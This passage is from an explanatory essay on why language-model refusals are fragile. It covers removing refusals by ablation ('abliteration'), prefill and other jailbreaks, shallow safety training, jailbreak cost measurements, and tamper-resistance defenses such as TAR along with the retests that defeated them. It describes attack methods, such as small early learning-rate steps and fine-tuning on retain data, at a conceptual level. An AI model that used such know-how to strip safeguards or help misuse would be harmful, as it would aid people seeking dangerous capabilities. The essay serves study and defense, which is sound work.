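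So the 2024 finding correctly describes what an edit can do, but it oversimplifies how models produce refusals. There is also evidence that refusing a request and representing it as harmful are separate processes. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues found a direction for each, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages. Under some jailbreaks, the model stopped refusing while its activations still represented the request as harmful.

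### Fifty neurons in Qwen3-4B

If a model can detect harm without refusing, its behavior after an edit depends on whether the edit removes the detection or the refusal. In *Perturbation Probing* (2026), Liu, Li and Wu of the security company Palo Alto Networks examined this in Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. They ranked 350,208 of its neurons, units that each compute one activation from others, by how much each influenced whether an answer opened with a refusing word, such as "Sorry", or a complying one, such as "Sure". The top 50 were all in the last fifth of the network.

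Disabling those 50 neurons cut the model's preference for a refusing first word by 64%, while disabling 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. Liu and colleagues then gave the altered model 520 harmful requests, and the form of its responses changed on 80% of them.

The altered model complied in only three of the 520 cases, however, and all three answers included a disclaimer about illegality. In 296 cases it replaced its stock refusal with a warning that the act was illegal or unethical, often followed by a discussion of the legal consequences. In another 96 it gave a hedged reply that was hard to classify. The warnings persisted even after Liu and colleagues had disabled 500 neurons.

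Joad and colleagues' explanation is that refusal training adds a thin layer of stock phrases to attitudes the model had already absorbed from ordinary text. As independent support for the earlier attitudes, they cite a 2024 finding by Kissane and colleagues that base models already refuse a substantial number of requests.

Another result from Liu and colleagues appears to contradict the low figure for compliance. In a smaller test on the 16 prompts they had used to find the neurons, they counted 12 of 14 refusals as having turned into compliance. They do not explain the difference. The smaller test sorted short answers into refusals and compliance, so it may have counted warnings as compliance, whereas the larger test, on 520 prompts, had a separate category for warnings. The larger test better indicates whether the model became dangerous.

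The results also varied between model families. Disabling the top 50 neurons weakened the preference for refusal by 39% in a small Llama 3.2 and a small Gemma 3, but not at all in Gemma 2 9B. A different kind of edit, using Joad and colleagues' combined direction, did undo 81% of refusals in Gemma 2 9B.

Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks that publicized the study, drew a starker conclusion. Its summary reports the 50 neurons and the 80%, calls refusal a "thin template layer" and recommends external filters, which the company sells. The summary leaves out that the altered model complied with only three of the 520 requests. The study shows that the stock refusal is fragile, but not that disabling 50 neurons gives owners a model that will help with whatever they ask.

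### Writing the direction back

People with access to the weights can also restore refusals. Qi and colleagues had shown that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, which is a problem for a hospital or bank that adapts an open-weight model to its own work. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, took five publicly available models that others had tuned for medicine, law or finance. Without further training, they obtained the refusal direction from the original model and wrote it into the weights of the tuned one. To limit the effect on ordinary requests, they changed only the part of the computation that was most active on harmful requests.

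The table gives the share of harmful requests that got past each model's refusals, first for requests in its own field and then for requests to which an automated search had added text chosen to defeat refusals. The last column gives the change, in percentage points, in how often the model refused harmless requests.

| Tuned model | Requests in its own field | Automated attack | Change in false refusals |
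|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 28.8% → 11.6% | 31% → 6% | +0.2 |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% → 6.5% | 66% → 43% | −0.8 |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5% → 7.1% | 62% → 47% | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0% → 5.4% | 36% → 0% | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8% → 7.0% | 66% → 1% | +1.3 |

False refusals rose by only 0.2 points on average, which is the most impressive result because simpler ways of strengthening refusal tend to make a model refuse everything. Adding the direction to the activations on every request, for example, raised false refusals by an average of 94 points. The safety gains were uneven. The finance version of Llama barely improved on finance requests, while the finance version of Gemma improved greatly but lost five points on a reading test. Chhabra and colleagues also adjusted the strength of the edit for each model, so a new model would need its own adjustment.

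The original model's direction worked better than the one extracted from the tuned model. A search for the reason in the medical Llama found that the signal along the refusal direction was about a quarter weaker than in the original, mainly because earlier layers passed on less of it. This suggests that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals more than it deletes them, which helps explain why a small edit could bring them back.

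An honest owner can therefore easily undo accidental damage, but an owner who dislikes the result can erase the direction again. Chhabra and colleagues expect that attacks designed around their method could get past it.

### From research result to download

People who work with these models call the removal of refusals "abliteration", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". By 2026 free software had automated it. In May the Financial Times used one such program to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to its article, reprinted in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model answered questions the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a toxin.

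The program's author, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, and that others had downloaded these 13 million times. He also said he had removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures about his own software. Even if the download count is accurate, it is a poor measure of the number of users, because one person can download many files.

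*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report on WXXI News, found over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, up from about 600 in 2024. According to a University of Nebraska research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, they outnumbered models whose refusals people had removed in other ways. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models in July, but he included those tagged "uncensored" or "heretic", so the difference between the two totals does not measure growth. Both totals count uploads, many of which may be versions of the same few originals.

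Google told the Financial Times that it evaluates its models before release and that abliteration is a known challenge for all open models. Meta declined to comment. GitHub, which hosts the program, said it bans material that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows code with educational value.

Abliteration.ai sells access to modified open-weight models, including the Chinese model GLM-5.3, so customers don't have to run them themselves. It offers the models through a web page and a programming interface, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a summary of reporting by TechCrunch. The company says its customers need such models to test defenses by imitating attackers, and some security firms agree that they are useful. Customers can set their own limits through a moderation layer, but the company had not introduced robust identity checks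 at the time of the report.

How often these models comply depends on who altered them and how. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article in the counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, reports a trial in which the organization Tech Against Terrorism sent terrorism-related requests to 27 models. The two altered models among them complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals. The article also says that abliteration is harder on larger models and can degrade their performance, which makes the 2024 scores less reassuring. But it cites a successful removal of refusals from Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion weights.

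The harm these models cause is harder to measure than their supply because they run on private computers, where no provider can see the requests. WXXI News found only anecdotes about their use. In one, a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI.

### The holder of the weights is the owner

A person who downloads a model is like a buyer with a Multics machine at home, whom the 1972 requirement never covered. They can change every item in the table that compared Multics with a language model, because they write the system prompt, can edit the weights and can alter the activations while the model runs. The refusals are not tamperproof against this person. The measured cost of removing them was under $5 in 2024, and in 2026 removal took less than ten minutes. Researchers have also tested whether special training can make the refusals harder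 to remove.

Unlike the Multics kernel, which restrained users on behalf of the machine's owner, refusals in published weights have to restrain the owner on behalf of a developer who no longer controls the copy. An intruder who loaded a forged tape on his own Multics machine still couldn't read the Pentagon's secrets, because they were on the Pentagon's disks. With a language model, the dangerous knowledge comes in the same download as the refusals. Once one person has edited out the refusals, others can copy the altered file as easily as the original.

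Not everyone who uses an open-weight model is its owner. If a hospital runs one on its own server, staff who can send it text but can't change its weights are subjects. Abliteration.ai's customers are also subjects, but the owner they depend on has deliberately removed the refusals. *Guardrails Under Test* points out that governments can act against a closed model because a single operator runs it in one place and can restrict or withdraw it. A company that sells access to altered models is also an operator, so a government could order it to stop. Such an order would not affect the copies that people run at home.

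## Jailbreak prompts: refusal fails while the weights stay the same

A person who can only send text to a model cannot fine-tune it or edit its weights, but can still jailbreak it. The jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged, so it isn't obvious that anyone has tampered with the model.

### Whether a prompt tampers with anything

If the protection is just the weights, a jailbreak causes an intact mechanism to make a wrong decision. Multics failed in this way when a user's address pointed to a harmless location during the supervisor's check and to a forbidden one during the write. Karger and Schell caused this without changing the supervisor, by giving it an input that its designers hadn't foreseen. Such a failure violates the requirement that the mechanism be small enough to analyze completely, because a complete analysis would find the inputs that cause wrong decisions before an attacker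 did. Nobody can analyze billions of weights that thoroughly.

But the protection may also include its working state, such as the identity record that Karger and Schell forged in Multics. In a language model, this state is the activations, which the computer calculates from the attacker's text. In that sense, the attacker tampers with the mechanism by writing to part of it. The Next Web's opinion piece *Aligning the model was never going to govern it* takes this view and concludes that a model can't enforce the rules meant to constrain it. Its main example is a related problem, instructions hidden in documents that an AI agent reads.

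There is some mathematics on the side of tampering. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, were studying how models learn from examples in a prompt, but their result covers any prompt. Inside a model, some layers combine information from all the text so far and pass the result to layers that multiply it by a table of weights, W. Let a be the list of numbers that such a layer receives for a given word when the prompt is absent, and a + d what it receives when the prompt is there. Then

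W(a + d) = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Here aᵀ is the vector a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of its entries. Multiplying ΔW by a gives Wd, which is what the prompt contributed. So the prompt has the same effect on the layer as adding ΔW to its weights, and ΔW is the smallest change that has this effect. It is also a very simple change, like the low-rank changes that fine-tuning services compute.

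The equation doesn't show that a jailbreak prompt is tampering, though. The computer never applies ΔW to the stored weights, and ΔW is different for each word because it depends on a. More importantly, the equation holds for every prompt, including a request for a soup recipe, and even for a model with random weights, so if equivalence to an edit were enough for tampering, all use of a language model would be tampering.

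Ordinary software reads hostile input all the time, and it suggests a better test for tampering, which is whether the input overwrites something the designers reserved for the program. When Jones's program asked for the file ALPHA, the file's name went into the supervisor's memory and influenced what the supervisor did next, but nobody would call that tampering. In a buffer overflow, by contrast, a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for an input but doesn't check the input's length, so the surplus overwrites neighboring memory, where the program may keep the address of the instruction it will run next. An attacker who chooses the surplus carefully can make the program run other instructions.

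By this test, an ordinary jailbreak is a wrong decision. The weights don't change, and the developer's instructions are still in the text the model reads, but the attacker's words have more influence on the output. The model passes the test partly because it has no protected area for the user to overwrite. The Multics supervisor kept the user's identity in a record that Jones's request couldn't change. A language model combines the developer's instructions, the user's message and its own reply so far into a single set of activations, and nothing in it separates the information used to make the decision from the text being judged.

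A user can cross one boundary, the special marker in the text that separates the user's message from the model's reply. Some interfaces let the user write the first words of the reply, which is called prefilling, and the model then continues as if the words were its own. This resembles the forged identity record, because the attacker puts a false entry where the mechanism's own output belongs. Prefilling is the kind of jailbreak that can most plausibly be called tampering. A provider can prevent it by not accepting such input, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can always do it.

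The classification matters because it points to different repairs. Damage from fine-tuning lasts until somebody restores the copy's weights, while a jailbreak's effect ends with the conversation and leaves nothing to restore. If jailbreaks are only wrong decisions, better refusal training should reduce them. If they happen because the refusal decision isn't isolated from the attacker's text, training will help but will always leave openings. The measurements fit the second explanation better, although training has improved a good deal.

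### Refusal in the first few words

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that a few examples could undo refusal training, but could not show why. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found a large part of the reason in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, by measuring where in its replies a model writes differently after refusal training.

They needed harmful replies to measure on, so they had the GPT-3.5 Turbo copy from the 2023 study, whose refusals were already gone, answer 330 harmful requests. They then went through each answer token by token, a token being one of the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At each position they compared the next-token probabilities from a base model with those from the same model after refusal training. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

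D = Σᵥ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) ),

where p(v) is the probability that the refusal-trained model gives to token v, and q(v) is the probability from the base model. D is zero when the two models agree completely.

In both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, D was far higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the refusal-trained model would continue it much as the base model would. The probability of a whole harmful reply h to a request x shows how this can happen:

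P(h | x) = P(first token | x) × P(the rest | x, first token).

Training can push this product to nearly zero by shrinking only the first factor. The second factor can stay close to 1, and the model will still look safe on a test that contains only harmful questions.

Qi and colleagues also showed that a reply's opening words can sharply reduce harmful answers without any refusal training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when they made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have learned from ordinary writing that text beginning with an apology rarely goes on to help. The refusal-trained Llama began its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases.

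The usual training doesn't teach a model to refuse after it has begun a harmful reply. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. Training that scores the model's own replies has the same gap, because a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening to penalize.

When Qi and colleagues started Llama's reply with five tokens of a harmful answer, it gave a harmful response 42.1% of the time. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changed the early tokens most. Six small adjustments to the weights raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, which fits the earlier finding that ten examples were enough.

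They proposed training the model to recover after starting a harmful answer. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 examples that each contained a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then a refusal. The harmful beginning was empty half of the time and otherwise had a random length of up to 100 tokens. To keep the model useful, they mixed in ordinary requests with its original answers. The table shows how often several attacks succeeded. Where it gives two figures, they come from two sets of test requests.

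| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Reply begun with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply begun with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for text that defeats refusals | 36.5%, 65.6% | 18.4%, 19.0% |
| Repeated sampling under varied settings | 54.9%, 84.3% | 11.3%, 1.0% |

The model lost little general quality. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Retraining worked least well against automated search, a 2023 attack that still succeeded nearly one time in five. The retrained model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data, though often less so than the original.

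Against that threat, Qi and colleagues tried a different defense, a fine-tuning procedure that resists changes to the probabilities of an answer's first five tokens. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama's rate of harmful answers was 4.6% instead of 88.9%, and Gemma's was 1.9% instead of 81.6%. Performance on harmless tasks fell somewhat, with Llama solving 37.4% of school mathematics problems, against 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. A provider could use this procedure in a fine-tuning service, but it does not stop someone who has the weights and can fine-tune them in the ordinary way.

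### How deep the fix goes

Recovery training worked for harmful openings of up to 40 tokens, the longest that Qi and colleagues tested. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested openings of up to 2,500 tokens. After openings of 500 tokens, the ordinary Gemma 2 9B refused to continue at most 1.3% of the time on each of four sets of requests, while a version with recovery training refused 47% to 61% of the time. Recovery training helped, but refusals kept falling as the openings grew, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that it "merely pushes the failure point deeper". Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which they considered deeply trained, refused less than 25% of the time after an opening of 100 tokens.

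They counted a refusal only if certain phrases appeared in the next 50 tokens, so they would have missed refusals that were worded differently or came later. They were also promoting their own remedy, though its results are informative about the cause. In the middle of a harmful answer, they inserted a second copy of the marker that opens the model's reply, and the models often refused at that point. With Claude Sonnet 4, this brought the refusal rate back above 95%, even after openings of 500 tokens. The activations at the inserted marker also separated harmful conversations from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy in every model family they examined.

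So a jailbroken model can still hold the information that its answer is harmful, as the study of Qwen3-4B's neurons and the work on separate directions for harm and refusal also suggested. It fails to turn that information into a refusal, a step that training has tied to the beginning of a reply. Multics checked the permission bits on every reference to a segment, whereas a model trained in the usual way does something like a single check at the start.

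Newer training methods have a stronger effect on later tokens in the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged method with standard preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It measures how strongly each method lowers the probability of each token in an unsafe answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average over three models was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with the staged method. The staged method also made the models more robust to prefilling.

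In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tried more than 20 ways of prefilling and found that it worked consistently against all major current open-weight models. Some large reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, resisted generic prefills but not ones tailored to the particular model. Hosted models are also susceptible. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was harder to misuse than its predecessor but slightly more susceptible to prefilling.

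### Measured refusal rates in 2026

Developers publish a system card, a document describing their tests, with each major model. OpenAI's cards include jailbreak tests of the model alone, without the classifiers and monitoring that protect it in use. These tests are the closest thing to a current measurement of refusal training by itself.

Progress has been uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reported that the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol was about as robust as GPT-5.5. OpenAI called the results directional because it was still revising the test. Two months later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement.

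Some of that gap may come from how OpenAI builds such tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of attacks that other models generated to defeat earlier GPT models, so those earlier models were bound to do badly on it. To see whether Astra had merely learned to recognize those attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in training, and Astra still refused at high rates. Astra also improved on its predecessors in a test where the attacker adapts over several turns of conversation.

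A model with a 91.5% refusal rate is still vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 83% of the time. This calculation is only illustrative because real attempts are not independent, and a model that refuses one request will probably refuse a similar one. OpenAI's adaptive test accounts for repeated attempts by counting the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt within the attacker's budget.

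OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse more kinds of requests from accounts the company considers high risk. The company makes that assessment itself, so a user can't change it just by claiming in a prompt to be a researcher.

### Hours and dollars

Attackers of a hosted model face the whole system, which may include a safety classifier. Outside testers usually test the system as a whole, so their results reflect how much work a jailbreak takes in practice but can overstate how much protection the model's refusals provide on their own.

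The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. The institute had found a universal jailbreak, which works across a range of harmful requests to the same model, in every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the models answered forbidden questions about as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

Some systems had become much harder to break. In tests on biological misuse, the institute's experts needed 10 minutes to break one leading system with a publicly known technique. They needed more than seven hours to break another, released six months later, and had to invent a technique. The institute credits additional layers of protection, including better safety training and real-time monitoring, so the fortyfold increase in time can't be attributed to refusals alone.

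Other subjects had received less attention. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) gave five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and said that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute's explanation is that robustness depends mainly on how much a developer invests in it.

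In 2026, the institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, The Decoder reported. It worked on all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. For GPT-5.6, the institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a vendor's article that summarizes OpenAI's system card. OpenAI said it had reproduced and mitigated the attacks.

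Other testers found GPT-5.6 Sol much harder to break. In July 2026 FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four leading models, all built from publicly documented techniques. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its press release, gives these results:

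| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The two results for Sol are compatible. The institute's specialists invent new attacks and had tested earlier versions, whereas FAR.AI used known techniques on the released product and described its standard as a minimum. OpenAI had used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. But as with the tiger teams of 1972, failing to find a flaw doesn't prove that none exists.

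Hours and dollars also don't measure what an attacker gains. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a common scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four ratings, each from zero to three: how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it covers, how easy it is to discover, and how easy it is to use. The group advises against relying on the draft yet.

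### What refusal training still achieves

Most people who make a harmful request ask directly instead of trying many attacks, and refusal training works well on these requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 gave harmless responses to single harmful requests at high rates, while refusing fewer harmless requests than nearly all recent models. However, the UK AI Security Institute found that systems answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

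Refusal training also makes jailbreaking harder for people who do try it. The institute estimates that a jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours would take a novice far longer. By then, many casual users will have given up. The delay also gives society time to prepare. The institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a dangerous capability appears and when malicious users can easily get it. The delay shrinks once somebody publishes a working prompt, because others can copy it until the provider blocks it.

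Refusal training also gives every unaltered copy of a model some protection on every subject the training covered. A classifier protects only the service that runs it, and a provider may aim it at a single subject, such as biological weapons. A hospital that installs an open-weight model without any filter still gets a model that refuses most plainly harmful requests from its staff. However, the developer can't fix that copy when somebody discovers a new jailbreak, so the prompt will keep working unless the hospital installs a newer version.

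## Training a model to resist modification: TAR and the retests of it

Removing refusals from an open-weight model is easy partly because the developer hasn't trained the model to resist it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., August 2024), by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, Lapis Labs and several universities, introduced a training method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). The researchers repeatedly fine-tuned a model as an attacker would, measured the damage to its safeguards, and adjusted the starting weights so that the next attack would do less damage.

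### How TAR works

They assumed an attacker who holds the weights and can do anything to them, but is limited to 1,000 to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights on a small batch of examples. They excluded anyone with a significant fraction of the computing power used to produce the model, since such a person could train a model without safeguards.

TAR has two versions. One is meant to keep a model refusing harmful requests. The other is meant to suppress what the model knows about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, so that it can't give useful answers even if it is willing to. The second version was tested on WMDP, a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. The questions cover expert knowledge close to the dangerous material but leave out the material itself.

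Training begins with a model that already has an ordinary, fragile safeguard. For refusals this is standard refusal training. For knowledge it is a preliminary round that pushes the model's activations on hazardous text toward random values. The program then repeats the following cycle, 100 times for refusals and 750 times for knowledge:

1. *Attack.* The program takes the current weights and fine-tunes them on harmful data for up to 64 steps.
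2. *Measure.* It scores the attacked model. In the refusal version, the score is better the more the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.
3. *Correct.* It works out which change to the weights would improve that score, and makes the change in the weights as they were before the attack.
4. *Preserve.* In the same update, it penalizes any loss of ordinary ability.

In symbols, with θ for the weights, the training looks for the θ that minimizes

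λ₁ · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and L_TR is a number that is small when the attacked model still behaves safely. E is the average over the different attacks that the program rehearses. The second term is

L_retain(θ) = L_LM(θ) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖².

L_LM measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. The other part grows as h_θ(x), the model's activations on a harmless passage x, moves away from the activations the model had before this stage of training. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of safety after an attack relative to ordinary ability.

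An exact solution would require tracing how a tiny change in the starting weights alters every later step of the attack, which takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights. Tamirisa and colleagues instead treated the attack's total effect as a fixed amount added to θ, so that a correction computed for the attacked model applies directly to the original. They also reused each 64-step attack by treating the 64 models it passes through as end points of shorter attacks. Even with these shortcuts, a model with 8 billion weights needed eight high-end graphics processors.

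The choice of L_TR was important. Earlier work had tried to maximize the attacker's loss, the error that fine-tuning reduces. A model trained that way learned to make the loss rise sharply during the attacker's first few steps, but the loss then quickly came back down. For the knowledge version, the team instead rewarded the attacked model for spreading its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens, which kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack.

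### What the first tests found

The team applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then tested it with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, many of which were not used in training. The table shows results for the knowledge version. "General knowledge" is accuracy on the unrelated subjects of a broad test, before and after TAR.

| Subject | Original model on WMDP | TAR model before attack | TAR model after attacks (average) | General knowledge |
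|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

With the best rival method, biosecurity accuracy recovered to an average of 61.3% after attacks. TAR did clearly better on these tests but lowered general knowledge scores by more than ten points. A weaker setting of λ₁ reduced that loss to about five points on the biosecurity model, but accuracy after attacks rose to 39.9%.

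The refusal version did much worse. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 72.5% of the time on average against the ordinary refusal-trained model. For the TAR model, the team gives two figures, 63.9% and 61.7%. TAR also lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3. A model that complies with more than 60% of harmful requests has lost most of its refusals, so the result that made TAR well known concerns suppressed knowledge.

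Some attacks succeeded even in the original tests. TAR resisted low-rank fine-tuning, which takes less compute and is used by many commercial services, much less reliably than full fine-tuning. An attack that trained first on harmless text and then on biosecurity text raised accuracy to 58.7% on an early version. The team added a 64-step version of that attack to the training, and accuracy after the full 500-step attack fell to 29.7%. They took this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them. It also suggests that TAR protects best against attacks similar to those used in its training, which is a problem because attackers can choose their method after training is finished.

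The paper's main claim was still broad. Its abstract says that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps, and its introduction mentions resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

### The same attacks, run again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested that claim on the biosecurity model TAR's developers released. They did not retest the refusal version, because the developers had reported only a marginal benefit from it.

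Qi and colleagues started by rerunning three of the original 1,000-step attacks with the original code. Two had reportedly failed completely, and the third had recovered accuracy only to about 45%. Because fine-tuning involves some randomness, mainly in the order of the training examples, they ran each attack five times with different random orders. The reported results fell within the range they obtained. But the best of the five runs exceeded 60% for all three attacks, close to the original model's accuracy, so an attacker would only have had to try a few more times.

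Tamirisa and colleagues later found why their own tests had missed this. A software library had been replacing the random seeds they chose with a default, so their test attacks used orders that had already appeared in TAR's training. After fixing the error, they reported that the safeguard held consistently for 500 steps and that results varied at 1,000. The tests in their revised work use 500 steps by default.

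Other small changes to the attack defeated the defense. Qi and colleagues noticed that the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps because the computed adjustments were very large, and suspected that these ruined the model before it could relearn anything. A schedule with smaller early steps avoided the spike and recovered most of the accuracy every time, so the defense had apparently relied on the attacker taking large steps at the start.

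They also fine-tuned the model only on TAR's own "retain" data, the harmless biology that the developers had wanted it to keep. WMDP accuracy largely returned even though this data did not contain the hazardous knowledge, so TAR had made that knowledge hard to reach without removing it. An earlier release of the model scored near 25% on the standard test but above 45%, without any fine-tuning, when the questions came in the model's usual chat format.

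Qi and colleagues also criticized averaging results across attacks. Of the original 28 attacks, 20 were variations on fine-tuning with the same biology dataset, and only two used the low-rank method that beat TAR. A mean over all 28 therefore gave little weight to the attacks that worked, and an attacker would use those.

RepNoise, a 2024 defense that pushes a model's activations on harmful text toward noise, failed in the same retests for similar reasons. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's tendency to answer harmful questions. Domenic Rosati, RepNoise's lead author, later tested TAR with Zeng and colleagues in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026). They measured how quickly fine-tuning restored a TAR model's biosecurity knowledge at five learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights. At four of the five, accuracy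 returned to between 61% and 64% within 66 to 126 steps, but at the smallest it was still 30.7% after 510 steps.

| Test of TAR's biosecurity version | Attack length | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues, original claim | Up to 5,000 steps | Safeguard resists most attacks |
| Tamirisa and colleagues, after correction | 500 steps | Safeguard holds consistently, but not always at 1,000 steps |
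| Qi and colleagues | 1,000 steps | Best of five runs above 60% accuracy in all three attacks |
| Rosati and colleagues | 66 to 126 steps | Accuracy of 61% to 64% at four of five learning rates |

The models and settings vary between rows, and a step can contain more or less text, so the step counts are not strictly comparable. But the gap between thousands of steps and about a hundred is too large for these differences to explain.

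### TamperBench

These retests covered a few defenses and focused mostly on suppressed knowledge. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of refusals in *TAMPERBENCH*, subjecting 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering. The models had up to 8 billion weights and came from several families, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened, one of them with TAR. The tampering included fine-tuning on harmful data, accidental damage from harmless data, and direct manipulation of the activations.

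They ran 40 trials with different settings for every pair of model and attack, about 7,500 in all. They scored the results with StrongREJECT, which rates each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1. A high score requires an answer that complies, is specific and sounds convincing, so a model gets a low score if it refuses, or if it agrees to help but produces vague nonsense.

They also excluded any trial in which the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general knowledge test, fell by more than 10% from its starting value, because an attack can destroy a model's intelligence along with its refusals. The limit is relative, so a model that began at 40% could fall to 36%. Without it, some ruined models scored as harmful on StrongREJECT although they probably could not have helped anybody.

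For each of the 21 models, including all the hardened ones, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 within that limit. Fine-tuning that also teaches the model to respond to a jailbreak pattern usually did the most damage.

Hossain and colleagues picked the most successful of the 40 trials after seeing the results, which raises the scores. This is the right choice for open weights, since an attacker can also run 40 trials and keep the best one. The exact scores are less reliable than the pattern, because StrongREJECT scores correlated only moderately with those from three other safety tests (between 0.54 and 0.71), and a convincing answer can still be wrong.

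They also cite a review by Casper and colleagues that describes the same gap across the field. Developers of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best result in tests by other people is several hundred steps.

### Attacks that skip the training

TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, but an attacker can also remove the refusal direction or prefill the model's reply, and neither requires training. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried both attacks on TAR and on a defense called SEAM.

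Wang and colleagues designed SEAM in 2025 to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Fine-tuning moves the weights against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Let g_h be the gradient for harmful answers and g_b the gradient for ordinary ones. A small step of size η that improves the model at harmful answers changes the ordinary loss by roughly

−η (g_h · g_b).

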